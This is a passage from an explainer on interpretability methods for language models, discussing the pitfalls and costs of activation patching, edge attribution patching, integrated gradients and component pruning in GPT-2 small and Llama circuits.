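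The counterfactual may also differ from the original input in unintended ways. When the start year is 01, the heads that Hanna and colleagues studied attend unusually little to it. Patching what determines their attention lowered performance by 15%, although ideally they would attend equally to any start year. Some of the measured effect may therefore reflect how GPT-2 treats "01" rather than how it compares years. Repeating the patch with other start years would help separate these effects.

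### Inputs the model never meets

After a patch, a neuron receives one head's output from one prompt and everything else from another, and there may be no real prompt that produces this combination. In the test of the whole greater-than circuit, the MLP layers received information about the real start year from some components and about 01 from others. A poor score could therefore mean either that the circuit is incomplete or that the conflicting inputs disrupted components that normally work.

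Patching one connection is less disruptive than removing a head everywhere, because other components still receive the head's normal output and so have no loss to compensate for. Components after the neuron can still compensate for its changed activation, unless the patch goes directly to the logits.

### Cost

Including the responses of later components would take a separate partial run of the model for each of GPT-2 small's nearly 2.9 million head-to-neuron pairs, on every prompt. The direct version avoids those runs but omits the neuron's effect through later layers.

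Edge attribution patching, the approximation behind Li and Subramani's first results, takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt. It applies gradient times input to the difference between a component's two outputs, so it is inaccurate when a patch switches a neuron on or off. It predicts that removing **h1** from neuron 1's input causes a loss of 4 logits, but the actual loss is 2. When a patch would turn on a neuron that is off, the method predicts no effect.

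A refined version uses integrated gradients instead. Li and Subramani compared the circuits it found with those from RelP. Of the heads and MLP layers that appeared in either circuit for a task, only 15% to 45% appeared in both, even in the two Llama models, where the methods' scores agreed best.

Haider and colleagues' pruning took about six minutes and 6 GB of memory on GPT-2 small, compared with 46 minutes and 33 GB for a method that prunes connections. It is faster and uses less memory because it trains one mask per component, while the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of components. But finding which head drives which neuron would still require patching the connections between the components that remain.
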